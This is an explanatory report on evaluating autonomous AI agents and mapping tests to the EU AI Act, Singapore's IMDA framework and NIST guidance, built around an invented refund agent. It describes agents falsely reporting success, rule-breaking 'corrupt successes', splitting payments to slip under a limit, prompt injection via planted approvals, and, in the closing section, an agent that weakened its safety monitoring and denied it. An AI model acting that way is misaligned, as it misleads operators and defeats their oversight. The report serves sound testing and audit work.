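# Measuring the performance of autonomous AI agents and tying the measurements to governance requirements

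## Agents, their traces and what can be measured

An autonomous AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal that a person has set. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after producing an answer, an agent can also search a database, change a record or pay out money, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. Companies already use agents to write software, deal with customers and do routine office work.

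Whoever deploys an agent has to find out how well it works and whether it complies with the statutes, contracts and company rules that apply to it. Measurements can help with both, because the same record of a run can be used to judge the agent's work and check its conduct. But measurements are easy to misread, usually because someone mistakes a measurement of one thing for a measurement of another.

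### The parts of an agent

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes features that agents have in common: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal the user defines.

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that may look up orders and issue refunds of up to 200 euros under a written policy. Larger refunds go to a human colleague. The agent's model is a language model that reads the request and produces the next step. Its instructions, a page of plain text, define its role and require it to consult the refund policy before paying anything. Memory holds information needed beyond a single exchange, such as an earlier complaint from the same customer. Planning is the model's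 ability to write out a series of steps before taking them. Tools are the functions through which the agent reaches other systems, and the shop provides three, for finding an order, opening the policy and issuing a refund. The scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is the ordinary software around the model that passes text to it, carries out its tool calls and returns the results.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, explains that a test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together. If the shop keeps its model but adds a tool or rewrites the instructions, it has a different agent from the one that was scored last month.

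How much an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats as separate properties. Action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which its tools and permissions determine. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to act, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. The shop could give the agent a wide action-space but little autonomy by allowing refunds of any size and having an employee approve each one. It could also do the reverse and let the agent only read orders, but without supervision. The refund agent is between these two cases. It can pay out only small sums, and nobody reviews refunds below 200 euros before the money is sent. A tester therefore has to examine those refunds most closely.

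### One run, step by step

An agent runs on a short loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the scaffold executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, hundreds of times in long tasks, until the model returns a final message. The model can also call a planning tool to write or revise its list of steps, so the plan is recorded along with the other tool calls.

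That ordered record of one run is the trace. Some authors call it a transcript or a trajectory. A short one from the shop could look like this:

| Step | Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | Goal | A customer reports that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for the money back |
| 2 | 2 s | Plan | Look up the order; check the policy on damaged goods; refund the price if the policy allows it; tell the customer |
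| 3 | 4 s | Tool call: look up order 4417 | Result: one kettle, 64 euros, paid by card, delivered nine days ago, no earlier refund |
| 4 | 6 s | Tool call: open the policy at "damaged goods" | Result: full refund to the original card if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery; one refund per order |
| 5 | 9 s | Tool call: refund 64 euros on order 4417 | Result: accepted |
| 6 | 12 s | Final message | The agent tells the customer that it has refunded 64 euros to the card |

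A span is one timed step within a trace, such as the order lookup at four seconds. OpenTelemetry is an open project that sets common formats for monitoring software, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard names for these steps. One span covers the whole invocation of the agent, and others cover each tool execution. Optional fields record the number of input and output tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The conventions still have "Development" status, so the names may change.

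Even a full trace leaves things out. In Bolin's example, the model's reasoning comes back as a readable summary and an encrypted block, so a reviewer can read the summary at best. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. After that, the original messages are no longer in the model's context, even though a reviewer may still read them.

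### Outcome and path

The outcome of the kettle run is the state of the shop's systems when the run ends. The payment ledger contains one refund of 64 euros on order 4417, and nothing else has changed. The path is the series of steps the agent took to reach that outcome, from the plan to the final message.

An agent's final message is part of the path, not the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Mismatches between the message and the outcome are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs on τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline, retail and telecom customers and compares the final state of the environment with the correct one. Of the 1,730 runs that failed this comparison, 36 per cent were false successes, in which the agent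 closed the conversation as though it had done the job. The share was 47 per cent in retail and 3 per cent in telecom, so a retailer cannot rely on a figure from another line of business.

An agent's path can look right in nearly every respect and still produce the wrong result. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark of customer-relationship tasks from the software company Salesforce, describes a run in which the agent charged a $15.50 purchase twice. The run passed the checks on the reply to the customer, the tools used and the order of their use. The error showed only in the database, where the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

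In the opposite case, the agent reaches a correct ending by breaking a rule. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. They sort an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and they argue that ordinary trace checks leave out communicating. Such checks confirm that the agent called the right tools with the right parameters, but not whether it described the policy or the refund accurately to the customer. Checking this in the kettle run means comparing the final message with the results at steps 3, 4 and 5.

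Checks on the outcome can also be wrong. τ²-bench marked Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 as failing a task after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and, by Anthropic's account, got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

### Four metrics

Four measurements cover most of what a trace and a final state can reveal about an agent's performance. They correspond to four of the measurements that *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines, under slightly different names, for judging agents by their goals, plans and actions. An agent can fail any one of the four while passing the other three, as small changes to the kettle run show.

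Goal completion is whether the run ended with what the user asked for. If the agent had planned to look up the order, read the policy and explain it, it could have followed its plan, written only true sentences and spent very little, but it would still have failed because the customer asked for a refund. A run can also fail less visibly, without any mistake by the agent, if the refund tool returns "accepted" and the bank rejects the transfer an hour later.

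Plan adherence is whether the agent's actions followed its stated plan, including any stated revisions. Suppose the plan had included asking for a photograph of the crack, which the shop's policy does not require, and the agent had skipped that step without saying so. The refund would still be correct and cost little to process, but the plan would have misled anyone who relied on it to know what the agent would do. The metric can be used only when the plan is visible, and two of the three agent systems that Jia and colleagues studied left no plan in their traces.

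Logical consistency is whether each step is based on what the agent had been told, seen and done. If the final message had promised the money within two days, the run would fail only on this measure, since no tool result included a date. Logical consistency overlaps somewhat with plan adherence, because Jia and colleagues also count unfinished items on the agent's own to-do list as a lapse of consistency. Under their definition, the forgotten photograph would count as a failure on both measures.

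Resource efficiency is how much money, time, computation and tool use the result took. An agent that planned to open all forty of the customer's past orders before the one in question, and did so, would pay the right refund but make forty unnecessary lookups. The waste is trivial in one run but large enough to budget for at fifty thousand runs a month. The extra lookups also expose customer data that the agent had no reason to read.

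### From a rule to a measurement

None of these four metrics directly measures whether the agent followed the shop's rules. Suppose the kettle had arrived 45 days ago, and the agent saw both the date and the 30-day limit but refunded it anyway because the customer was upset. The customer would still have the money, and the agent could have stated that exact plan and carried it out in three calls. A strict judge of consistency might object that the refund contradicts the policy the agent had just read, but a tester should not rely on that to detect a forbidden payment.

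Rules need their own measurements, which involve a requirement, a metric, a threshold and evidence. A requirement is a statement of what must hold, such as that no refund above 200 euros is issued without a colleague's approval. A metric is a quantity computed from runs, here the share of runs that contain an unapproved refund above 200 euros. A threshold is the value the metric must reach or stay under, such as zero in 500 test runs, and the tester should set it before seeing the results. Evidence is the material another person needs to recompute the metric and get the same answer. For the refund rule, that would be the ledger entries, the approval records, the traces and the code of the check. NIST, the US standards institute, is developing automated checks of this kind that run inside an agent's workflow and collect their results in a machine-readable audit trail.

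Most of the difficulty is in turning a requirement into a metric. Whether a run "complied with the policy" is a poor question, even for a capable judge. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automatic evaluators with human labels on τ²-bench runs. On policy compliance, every evaluator matched the human labels less well than a rule that marks every run compliant (0.595 to 0.672, against 0.688). The paper proposes converting each policy clause, such as "One refund per order", into a test on individual events in the trace, and setting aside clauses that need interpretation, such as "Treat customers fairly".

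### What a success rate leaves open

Vendors and operators often quote one number, such as an agent that resolves 92 per cent of requests. If the check behind that number only compares the final database with the expected one, it can't detect violations of whole classes of rules. An agent that skipped step 4 and refunded the kettle without opening the policy would leave the same ledger entry as an agent that read the policy.

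A little arithmetic shows how loosely the rate constrains rule-breaking. Let *s* be the share of runs that succeed, *v* the share that break a rule, and *c* the share that do both, the corrupt successes. Rule-breaking runs are either corrupt successes or failures, so

*v* ≤ *c* + (1 − *s*).

If 92 per cent of runs succeed and none of those successes is corrupt, between 0 and 8 per cent of all runs may have broken a rule. If the rate of corrupt successes, *c*, is unknown, the success rate gives no useful upper limit on the share of runs that broke a rule.

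Banerjee and colleagues built their benchmark so that *c* is zero for the rules it checks, because a run succeeds only if it passes every check specified for its task, including any prohibitions. On the tasks with prohibitions, agents passed every check in 66.8 per cent of 2,640 trials. A separate count found breaches in 8.8 per cent of trials, whereas the pass rate alone shows only that the figure was at most about a third. In 644 of the 876 failed trials, the agent respected the prohibitions but failed another part of the task. The compliance figure also needs caution, because an agent may avoid a breach only because it did nothing or never had access to the forbidden tool.

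Estimates of *c* vary widely among tests that do not rule it out. Cao and colleagues rescored the successes of three models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and found that between 27 and 78 per cent of them were corrupt. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68 per cent to 61 when all successes counted, but trailed it by 16 per cent to 27 when only clean ones did. They used a broad standard that covered misstated policies and unanswered questions as well as forbidden actions. A language model did the judging, though a manual review of the 131 airline cases upheld more than nine in ten. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) counted only breaches of rules written as program checks, and on τ²-bench's airline tasks it found 1 among 152 successes in one set of runs and 10 among 189 in another. These counts are low because a forbidden change to the database usually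 leaves the final state wrong as well, so the run fails anyway. But this does not catch every breach. On the same airline tasks, 17 of 98 passing runs by another model broke a rule, as did 71 of 570 successes on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide malicious instructions in an agent's data.

So the shop cannot assume that its success check will catch agents that break rules, and it has to count breaches separately. The need is clearest when the goal conflicts with a rule, as when a customer wants a 240-euro refund and the colleague who could approve it has gone home. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) consists entirely of such situations. Because an agent can fully complete these tasks only by breaking a rule, the agent with the highest completion rate is the one that broke the most rules. The benchmark scores agents from tool logs and server state, never from their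 own reports.

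## What rules ask of agents and how to write them as tests

To count breaches, the shop first needs a list of the rules that apply to its agent. It wrote some itself, such as the 200-euro limit. Others come from legislatures and public agencies, and a tester should note beside each one whether it is binding. Breaking a law can lead to a fine, but guidance is binding only where a contract, a regulator or the company's own policy adopts it.

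### The EU AI Act

The main binding law for agents is the EU AI Act, which has no separate category for them. An agent counts as an "AI system", like a credit-scoring model or a medical image reader, and the duties that apply depend mostly on what people use it for.

The duties on logs, accuracy and oversight apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and border management. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. Many agents fall outside both annexes, including the refund agent, which handles customer complaints. If the shop used the same model and scaffold to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, that agent would be high-risk. Consumer and data-protection law still apply to the refund agent, and the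 shop may find the Act's duties useful as a checklist.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 14, 15, 19 and 26. Article 72, on monitoring, is in another chapter, but it probably has little effect before the same dates because it concerns only high-risk systems and the delay also covers the provisions that define them.

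Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The record must help people notice when a system may present a risk or has undergone a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. An agent's log would not adequately help people notice such changes if it omitted which version of the instructions and tools was in use. The record must also support monitoring by the provider, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and by the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both the provider and the deployer.

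Article 12 itemises what logs must record for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Other high-risk systems need a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and two logging standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, are meant to supply more detail. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

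Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance over the system's life. The provider chooses the accuracy metrics but must declare them, and the levels reached, in the instructions for use. A deployer can then rerun the measurements and compare the results with the declared levels. Robustness includes resilience to errors and faults in the system's environment, which for an agent would include a tool that times out or returns nonsense.

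Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Both companies must monitor the system after launch. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor its operation and report risks to the provider. Testing the agent only before launch would therefore not satisfy the Act, even if the agent passed every test.

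### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own, but IMDA wrote it specifically for agents, and it is much closer to a test plan. IMDA issued it in January 2026 and published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA suggests testing four things before an agent goes live. Task execution is whether the agent completes its task accurately. Policy compliance is whether it follows set procedures and asks for human approval when it should. Tool calling is whether it calls the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order. Robustness is how it responds to errors and unusual cases. The tests should cover the whole workflow as well as the final answer, and should run in conditions close to real use. IMDA also recommends repeating them with small changes to the input, because an agent may behave differently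 on a second attempt. Apolitical reports that separate guidance on testing agents is in preparation.

The framework also covers limits on an agent's powers. An agent should have only the tools and data its task needs, it should follow a written procedure where one exists, and the operator should be able to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits that hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. If the shop writes "never refund more than 200 euros" in the instructions, the model may fail to apply the rule, or a customer may persuade it to refund more. A refund tool that rejects larger sums enforces the limit whatever the model does.

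Human involvement comes in four levels:

- The agent proposes and a person operates, reviewing and approving every action.
- The agent and a person collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, and the person can take over at any time.
- The agent operates and a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.
- The agent operates and a person observes, perhaps auditing its actions afterwards.

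One agent can be at two levels at once. The refund agent is at the third level for refunds above 200 euros and at the fourth for smaller ones, so it needs two tests. For refunds above the limit, the tester checks whether approval came before payment. For smaller refunds, nobody can prevent a mistake, so the tester measures how soon an audit would find one.

IMDA uses the example of Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent for its own IT requests, to show how to decide which level suits which task. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent alone, with an audit of a sample every two weeks. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The agent may not handle the remaining 10 per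 cent, which include security changes.

### Guidance in the United States

In the United States, NIST launched a programme on agents in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its guidelines as voluntary and intended to inform industry-led standards. They may still matter in practice, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out that NIST's frameworks often influence what buyers put in contracts and what supervisors expect of banks.

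Much of what NIST has published since then is still in draft. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework, the general guide that many organisations already follow. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. Several of these documents refer to "super intelligence", which may confuse readers because it is the current administration's term for all AI, including a refund agent.

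The most useful of these publications for a tester is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The practices include limiting each agent's access to what its task needs, preserving evidence after an incident and working with independent auditors.

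The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. "Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker prompted. If the refund agent paid out 5,000 euros on its own initiative, that would probably count. The same payment would not count if the agent made it because a customer had hidden an instruction in a complaint, even though the shop would lose the same amount. A tester who reports "no control incidents" should therefore report successful attacks as a separate figure.

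### Qualities without numbers

Nearly all of these texts name a quality without specifying how much of it is enough. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy. IMDA recommends an alert when an agent makes "too many" repeated tool calls within a specified time, and leaves the count and the time to the operator. The six-month period for keeping logs is one of the few figures in these duties.

The AI Act doesn't set an error rate because the same article has to cover an agent that marks exams and one that helps run a power grid, and no single rate would suit both. As a result, the organisation under test usually sets its own pass mark, so a tester should find out who chose the figure, when, and on what grounds.

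A contract may set the threshold. Otherwise, the shop may base it on how often its human staff make the same mistake, or work backwards from the loss it can accept. At fifty thousand runs a month, if 1 per cent of runs end in a wrong refund and the average overpayment is 30 euros, the shop loses 15,000 euros a month. If it can accept a loss of only 3,000 euros, the threshold has to be 0.2 per cent. This calculation leaves out customers who are wrongly refused a refund. Those errors need a separate threshold, because otherwise the agent could pass by refusing everyone.

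### From a duty to a test

For example, under IMDA's item on tool calling, an agent should call the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. Two competent testers could check this and reach opposite results, because the item doesn't specify most of the test. They would need to agree on six things before running it.

To write a rule as a test, testers need to specify the tasks covered, an exact quantity to measure, a threshold and a required confidence. They need to specify the tasks because a result holds only for the kind of request in the sample. An agent that handles refund requests for broken kettles perfectly may fail when a customer has two orders and mentions only one. The quantity might be the share of runs in which the agent both opened the relevant policy before calling the refund tool and refunded the right order, and the threshold might be 98 per cent. The required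 confidence is how sure the testers want to be, from a limited number of runs, that the true rate meets the threshold. An agent that succeeds in 49 of 50 runs has scored 98 per cent, but this is weak evidence that its true rate is at least that high.

The evidence kept must identify the agent's version and let someone else recompute the result. The last part of the test is the action to take if the agent fails, such as blocking the release or requiring approval for every refund. This part is easy to leave out, and without it a failed test may change nothing. The person who has to take the action should agree to it before anyone knows whether it will delay a launch.

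One of IMDA's case studies shows how much a test depends on the choice of tasks. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had an internal agent that answered questions about its business, and each employee was supposed to see only the data they had rights to. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested this with seven user accounts across four areas of the business. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and tried to get the forbidden data indirectly over several turns. For instance, someone with access only to property data would ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. The testers compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts, so they could detect a leak even when the agent did not state a figure outright. Testing only direct requests would have been quicker but could have missed the most important leaks.

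### Yes-or-no checks

Many duties are too broad to measure with a single quantity. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *PentestJudge* with agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a computer network to find its weaknesses. A client wants such an agent to break in while staying within the agreed scope and not disrupting the network. These requirements are hard to judge as a whole from a trace with more than a hundred tool calls.

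They arrange the requirements as a tree. The top describes a good test in general, and each branch divides into narrower requirements until every end point, or leaf, is a statement that a judge can mark true or false from the trace. One leaf under "The agent respects the scope document", for example, states that the agent never interacted with one named machine. Each leaf scores 1 or 0 and has a weight that the tree's designer chooses. The score of every branch is the weighted average of the parts below it.

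For the refund agent, "follows the refund policy" could divide into eligibility, payment and communication. An eligibility leaf might be "the customer reported the damage within 30 days of delivery". Payment leaves might be "the order had no earlier refund" and "the money went to the original card". A communication leaf might be "the amount in the final message equals the amount in the ledger". Ordinary code can check all four using the shop's records and the trace. A leaf such as "the agent explained the refusal clearly" needs a person or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's work). IMDA likewise suggests fixed checks for structured tool calls, and model or human judgement for free text.

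The division also shows where a failure occurred. If the eligibility leaves fail, the agent is probably misreading the policy, while failures under communication suggest that it does the right thing but describes it badly. The shop would fix these problems in different ways, and a single compliance score would not show which one the agent has.

The weighted average is less suitable for governance. Suppose the shop has ten leaves of equal weight and a pass mark of 0.85. A run that pays 240 euros without approval but does everything else correctly scores 0.9 and passes. Raising the weight of the approval leaf would help, but then someone has to decide how many polite and accurate messages make up for one unauthorised payment. A better approach is to keep prohibitions out of the average and require a run to comply with all of them. Evaluators can then use the average to compare agents that have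 met that condition.

A tree can also be incomplete. An agent that refunds the wrong customer may get full marks if no leaf checks for that. One remedy is to read a sample of traces without looking at the checks, note any objectionable behavior, and then see whether a leaf covers it.

Writing all this by hand is slow, but two open-source tools can now help. QCon AI's *From Intent to Enforcement* (2026), a summary of a talk by Mehrnoosh Sameki of Microsoft, describes both. ASSERT turns plain-language requirements for what an agent should and should not do into tests that it can run, including multi-turn conversations. The Agent Control Specification is a common format for attaching policies to particular points in a run: the user's input, the exchange with the model, each tool call and the final output. At each point, a fixed rule, a classifier or an LLM judge can return a decision in a standard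 form, and the agent's platform then enforces it.

The two tools work on the same requirement at different times. ASSERT could turn the sentence "refunds above 200 euros need a colleague's approval" into a test conversation in which an angry customer demands a refund of 240 euros. Under the Agent Control Specification, the shop could attach a rule to the refund tool that blocks the payment if no approval exists. Failures in testing can suggest new rules, and records from live use can suggest new tests. The summary reports no measurements of how well either tool works. Automation also leaves any ambiguity in the requirement unresolved. If "200 euros" could mean per payment or per order, a generated test will use only one meaning, possibly without anyone at the shop noticing. Someone who knows the policy therefore has to read the generated tests before the shop relies on them.

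### Three kinds of requirement

Most of the duties above, binding or not, fall under three demands on an agent: its results should be independently checkable, its actions should leave a record that an outsider can follow, and it should stay within set limits. The table links each demand to measurements, including the four metrics defined earlier.

| Requirement | Metrics | Evidence | Typical failures |
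|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable outputs | Goal completion, judged from the final state; logical consistency, as the share of statements to the customer that a tool result supports | Ledger and order records; final messages; code of the check | The agent reports a refund that the bank rejected; the check confirms the amount but ignores which order it belongs to |
| Auditable logs | Share of ledger changes with a matching entry in a trace; plan adherence, which needs a plan in the trace | Traces; versions of the model, instructions and tools; approval records | The trace contains no plan; an approval lacks the approver's name; staff can delete the traces of failed runs |
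| Resource limits | Share of runs that exceed a cap; number of attempts that a control refused; resource efficiency, as cost, time and calls per completed task | Ledger; bills from the model supplier; the tools' own records of refused calls | The cap exists only in the instructions; the agent splits one payment into two; the counter ignores repeated attempts |

The rows depend on one another. Nobody can show that a payment stayed within its limit if the approval records are unreliable, so it makes sense to test the logs first.

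### One row in full: the refund limit

The shop's limit on refunds is a resource limit. The simplest metric for it, the share of runs that contain an unapproved refund above 200 euros, misses split payments. An agent could settle a 240-euro claim with two payments of 120 euros, and the run would count as clean. This may happen without any intent to evade the limit, if the tool rejects a 240-euro refund and the agent then tries a smaller amount.

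So the shop decides that the limit applies to each order. For an order *o*, let *U*(*o*) be the total that the agent has ever refunded on that order without a valid approval. An approval is valid if it names the order, covers the amount and has an earlier time than the payment. A run fails if, when it ends,

*U*(*o*) > 200 euros for any order *o*.

The word "ever" matters because a customer may come back. If the agent refunded 150 euros last week and refunds another 90 today, each conversation looks harmless on its own, but *U* is 240. Both examples also break the shop's rule of one refund per order, which has its own check. The limit check should still catch them, in case the shop later relaxes that rule.

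The shop writes 500 simulated requests in which the agent could plausibly go over the limit. Some customers ask for 240 euros outright, and others suggest splitting the refund into two payments. Some orders already have a refund. In some runs the colleague never answers, and in others the customer's message includes a sentence that imitates an approval. The shop leaves out routine requests for 64 euros because they give the agent no occasion to break the limit and would dilute the result.

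The threshold is zero failures. If all 500 runs pass, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate on such requests is below about 0.6 per cent. If a thousand customers a month ask for more than 200 euros, a rate just under 0.6 per cent would mean about six unauthorised payments a month. A few hundred more runs would not lower that number much.

The shop therefore also puts the limit into the refund tool, which adds up earlier refunds on the order and checks for an approval before it pays. Testers can test the tool without the model. They send it requests for 199.99, 200.00 and 200.01 euros, two requests at the same moment, and one with an approval that belongs to another order. Because the tool follows fixed rules, testers can learn more about the limit from a few dozen well-chosen cases than from thousands of further conversations.

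With the limit in the tool, the 500 conversations are still useful for counting the attempts that the tool refused. Some of these may be what NIST, NSA and CISA call near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents. The shop allows at most five refused attempts and has someone read each one. An agent that makes forty may be safe to run with this tool, but it is a poor choice for any task with looser limits.

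As evidence, the shop keeps the ledger entries, the approval records, the tool's list of refused calls, the 500 traces, the code that computes *U* and the version of every component. It takes the payments from the ledger because the agent might describe a payment wrongly but cannot edit the ledger. One payment over the limit blocks the release until the shop has fixed the cause and repeated all 500 runs. If there are more than five refused attempts, the shop revises the instructions. After release, the same calculation runs every night on real orders, and any value of *U* above 200 switches off the refund tool until a manager has investigated.

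### When the duty is a judgement

Human oversight under Article 14 is harder to write as a test than a refund limit, which is already a number. A lawyer could fairly object to treating the two the same way, because whether oversight is appropriate depends on the situation, what could go wrong and who is watching. A company that replaces "appropriate" with a target has changed the duty, and it may meet the target while its oversight gets worse.

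The measurements that IMDA recommends show the problem. One is the override rate, meaning how often people reject or change what an agent proposes. A low rate may mean that they approve everything without reading it. Another is response time, since very fast approvals may point to fatigue or too much trust in the agent. Neither measurement proves that the reviews are poor. If the shop's colleague reviews 200 large refunds in a month and rejects four, the override rate is 2 per cent. The colleague could be careless, or the agent could be right 98 per cent of the time. If the shop set a minimum override rate of 5 per cent, the colleague could meet it by rejecting six more refunds that should have been approved.

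The shop can run a better test by mixing 20 faulty requests into the colleague's queue, such as refunds on orders long past the 30-day limit, with a safeguard so that none of them pays out. If the colleague approves 15 of them, the oversight is not working, regardless of what is in the written procedure. The shop could not establish this by discussing what "appropriate" means.

Catching every planted error does not show that oversight is appropriate. A colleague who catches all 20 may still be afraid to refuse a real refund because a manager complains about slow replies. That would bear on the authority and support that Article 26 requires, and the shop would learn of it from interviews. A catch rate also cannot show that 200 euros is the right point at which to involve a person. So the objection is correct that measurements cannot establish that oversight is appropriate, but they can show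 that it is inadequate, and the shop should decide in advance which results would count as failure. For what the tests cannot establish, the shop should keep the duty in its original words beside them and have a named person write down why the arrangement is good enough, so that an auditor can disagree with the reasons as well as the figures.

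## Keeping logs that an auditor can rely on

An auditor can trust the shop's test of its refund limit only if the records behind it are complete and nobody has altered them.

### What a log must hold

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European logging standard known as prEN 18229-1, offers a workable definition of the goal. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, it explains, traceability means that someone can reconstruct from automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let a regulator or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A saved conversation is not enough for that. For the kettle run, the log would need to hold the following:

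| Item | In the kettle run |
|---|---|
| Authority | The customer's request; the standing permission to refund up to 200 euros, and the manager who granted it |
| Versions | Exact model name; release of the scaffold and of each tool |
| Instructions | The full text in force at that moment, or a reference to a stored copy |
| Tool calls | Inputs and result of the order lookup, the policy lookup and the refund |
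| State before and after | Refunds on order 4417: 0 euros before, 64 euros after |
| Approvals | None needed here; otherwise who approved which amount, and when |
| Cost and time | Start and end of each step; tokens used; price paid |

The log needs the state before and after the refund because the tool's "accepted" response doesn't show how much the customer received. If the tool timed out and silently tried again, the trace could contain one call and one "accepted" even though the customer was refunded twice and received 128 euros. The log also needs the policy text that the agent saw. If the shop shortens its 30-day limit to 14 days next month, an auditor who checks old refunds against the new policy will wrongly flag refunds that were allowed when the agent made them.

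Logs should also record when something expected does not happen. The CEN draft counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event. If a colleague never answers a request for approval, the log should record that the request expired. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the colleague never answered or the answer was lost.

### One span of the refund

OpenTelemetry's conventions supply standard names for many of these items. With the field names from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the refund at step 5 of the kettle run could look like this:

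| Field | Value | In the log by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Span name | `execute_tool issue_refund` | Yes |
| Trace, span and parent identifiers | Three codes that place the step within the run | Yes |
| Start and end | 9.0 s and 9.8 s | Yes |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Yes |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `issue_refund` | Yes |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_0003` | Yes, if available |
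| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Order 4417, 64 euros | No |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Accepted | No |
| `shop.refunds.before`, `shop.refunds.after` | 0 and 64 euros | Only if the shop adds them |
| `shop.approval.id` | None required | Only if the shop adds it |

With the default settings, an auditor could see that the agent called the refund tool and that the call took 0.8 seconds without an error. The log would omit the order, the amount, the customer's message, the agent's instructions and its reply. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out because it can be expensive to store, may fall under privacy rules and often needs tighter access controls than ordinary performance data. These are good reasons, but a company that relies on the defaults may be unable to reconstruct a refund, however many spans it collects.

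The conventions allow two alternatives. Developers can put the content in the spans, which suits testing before launch. In production, where volumes are large or the data is sensitive, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. The document doesn't yet define a common format for those references (it has only a "TODO"), so the organization will need to explain its own format to an auditor.

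The field names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes for generative AI in each of five successive releases, 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. In June 2026 the project moved these conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). The shop should therefore record exactly which copy of the conventions its software follows. Otherwise someone may search old logs for a new field name, find no records and conclude that nothing happened.

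Even a field with a stable name can hold different quantities. Suppose a model call uses 1,000 new input tokens and 9,000 cached ones, which the supplier has kept from an earlier call and charges less for. The convention's input count includes both, for a total of 10,000. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, points out that OpenAI's count also includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's includes only the new ones. A company that copies both suppliers' counts into the same field would log 10,000 tokens for the OpenAI call and 1,000 for an identical Anthropic call.

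Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding out why an agent is slow, but a customer may dispute a refund whose trace the system discarded. The shop should keep the trace of every run that changes something outside the agent, and sample only the rest.

### Who writes the record

An agent's account of a run comes from the model whose conduct the auditor wants to check. If the model misread a tool result, its summary will probably repeat the mistake, and agents often report failed tasks as successful. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. The agent's account is still worth keeping as evidence of what it told the customer, but the shop also needs a record of the agent's actions from software that the agent does not control.

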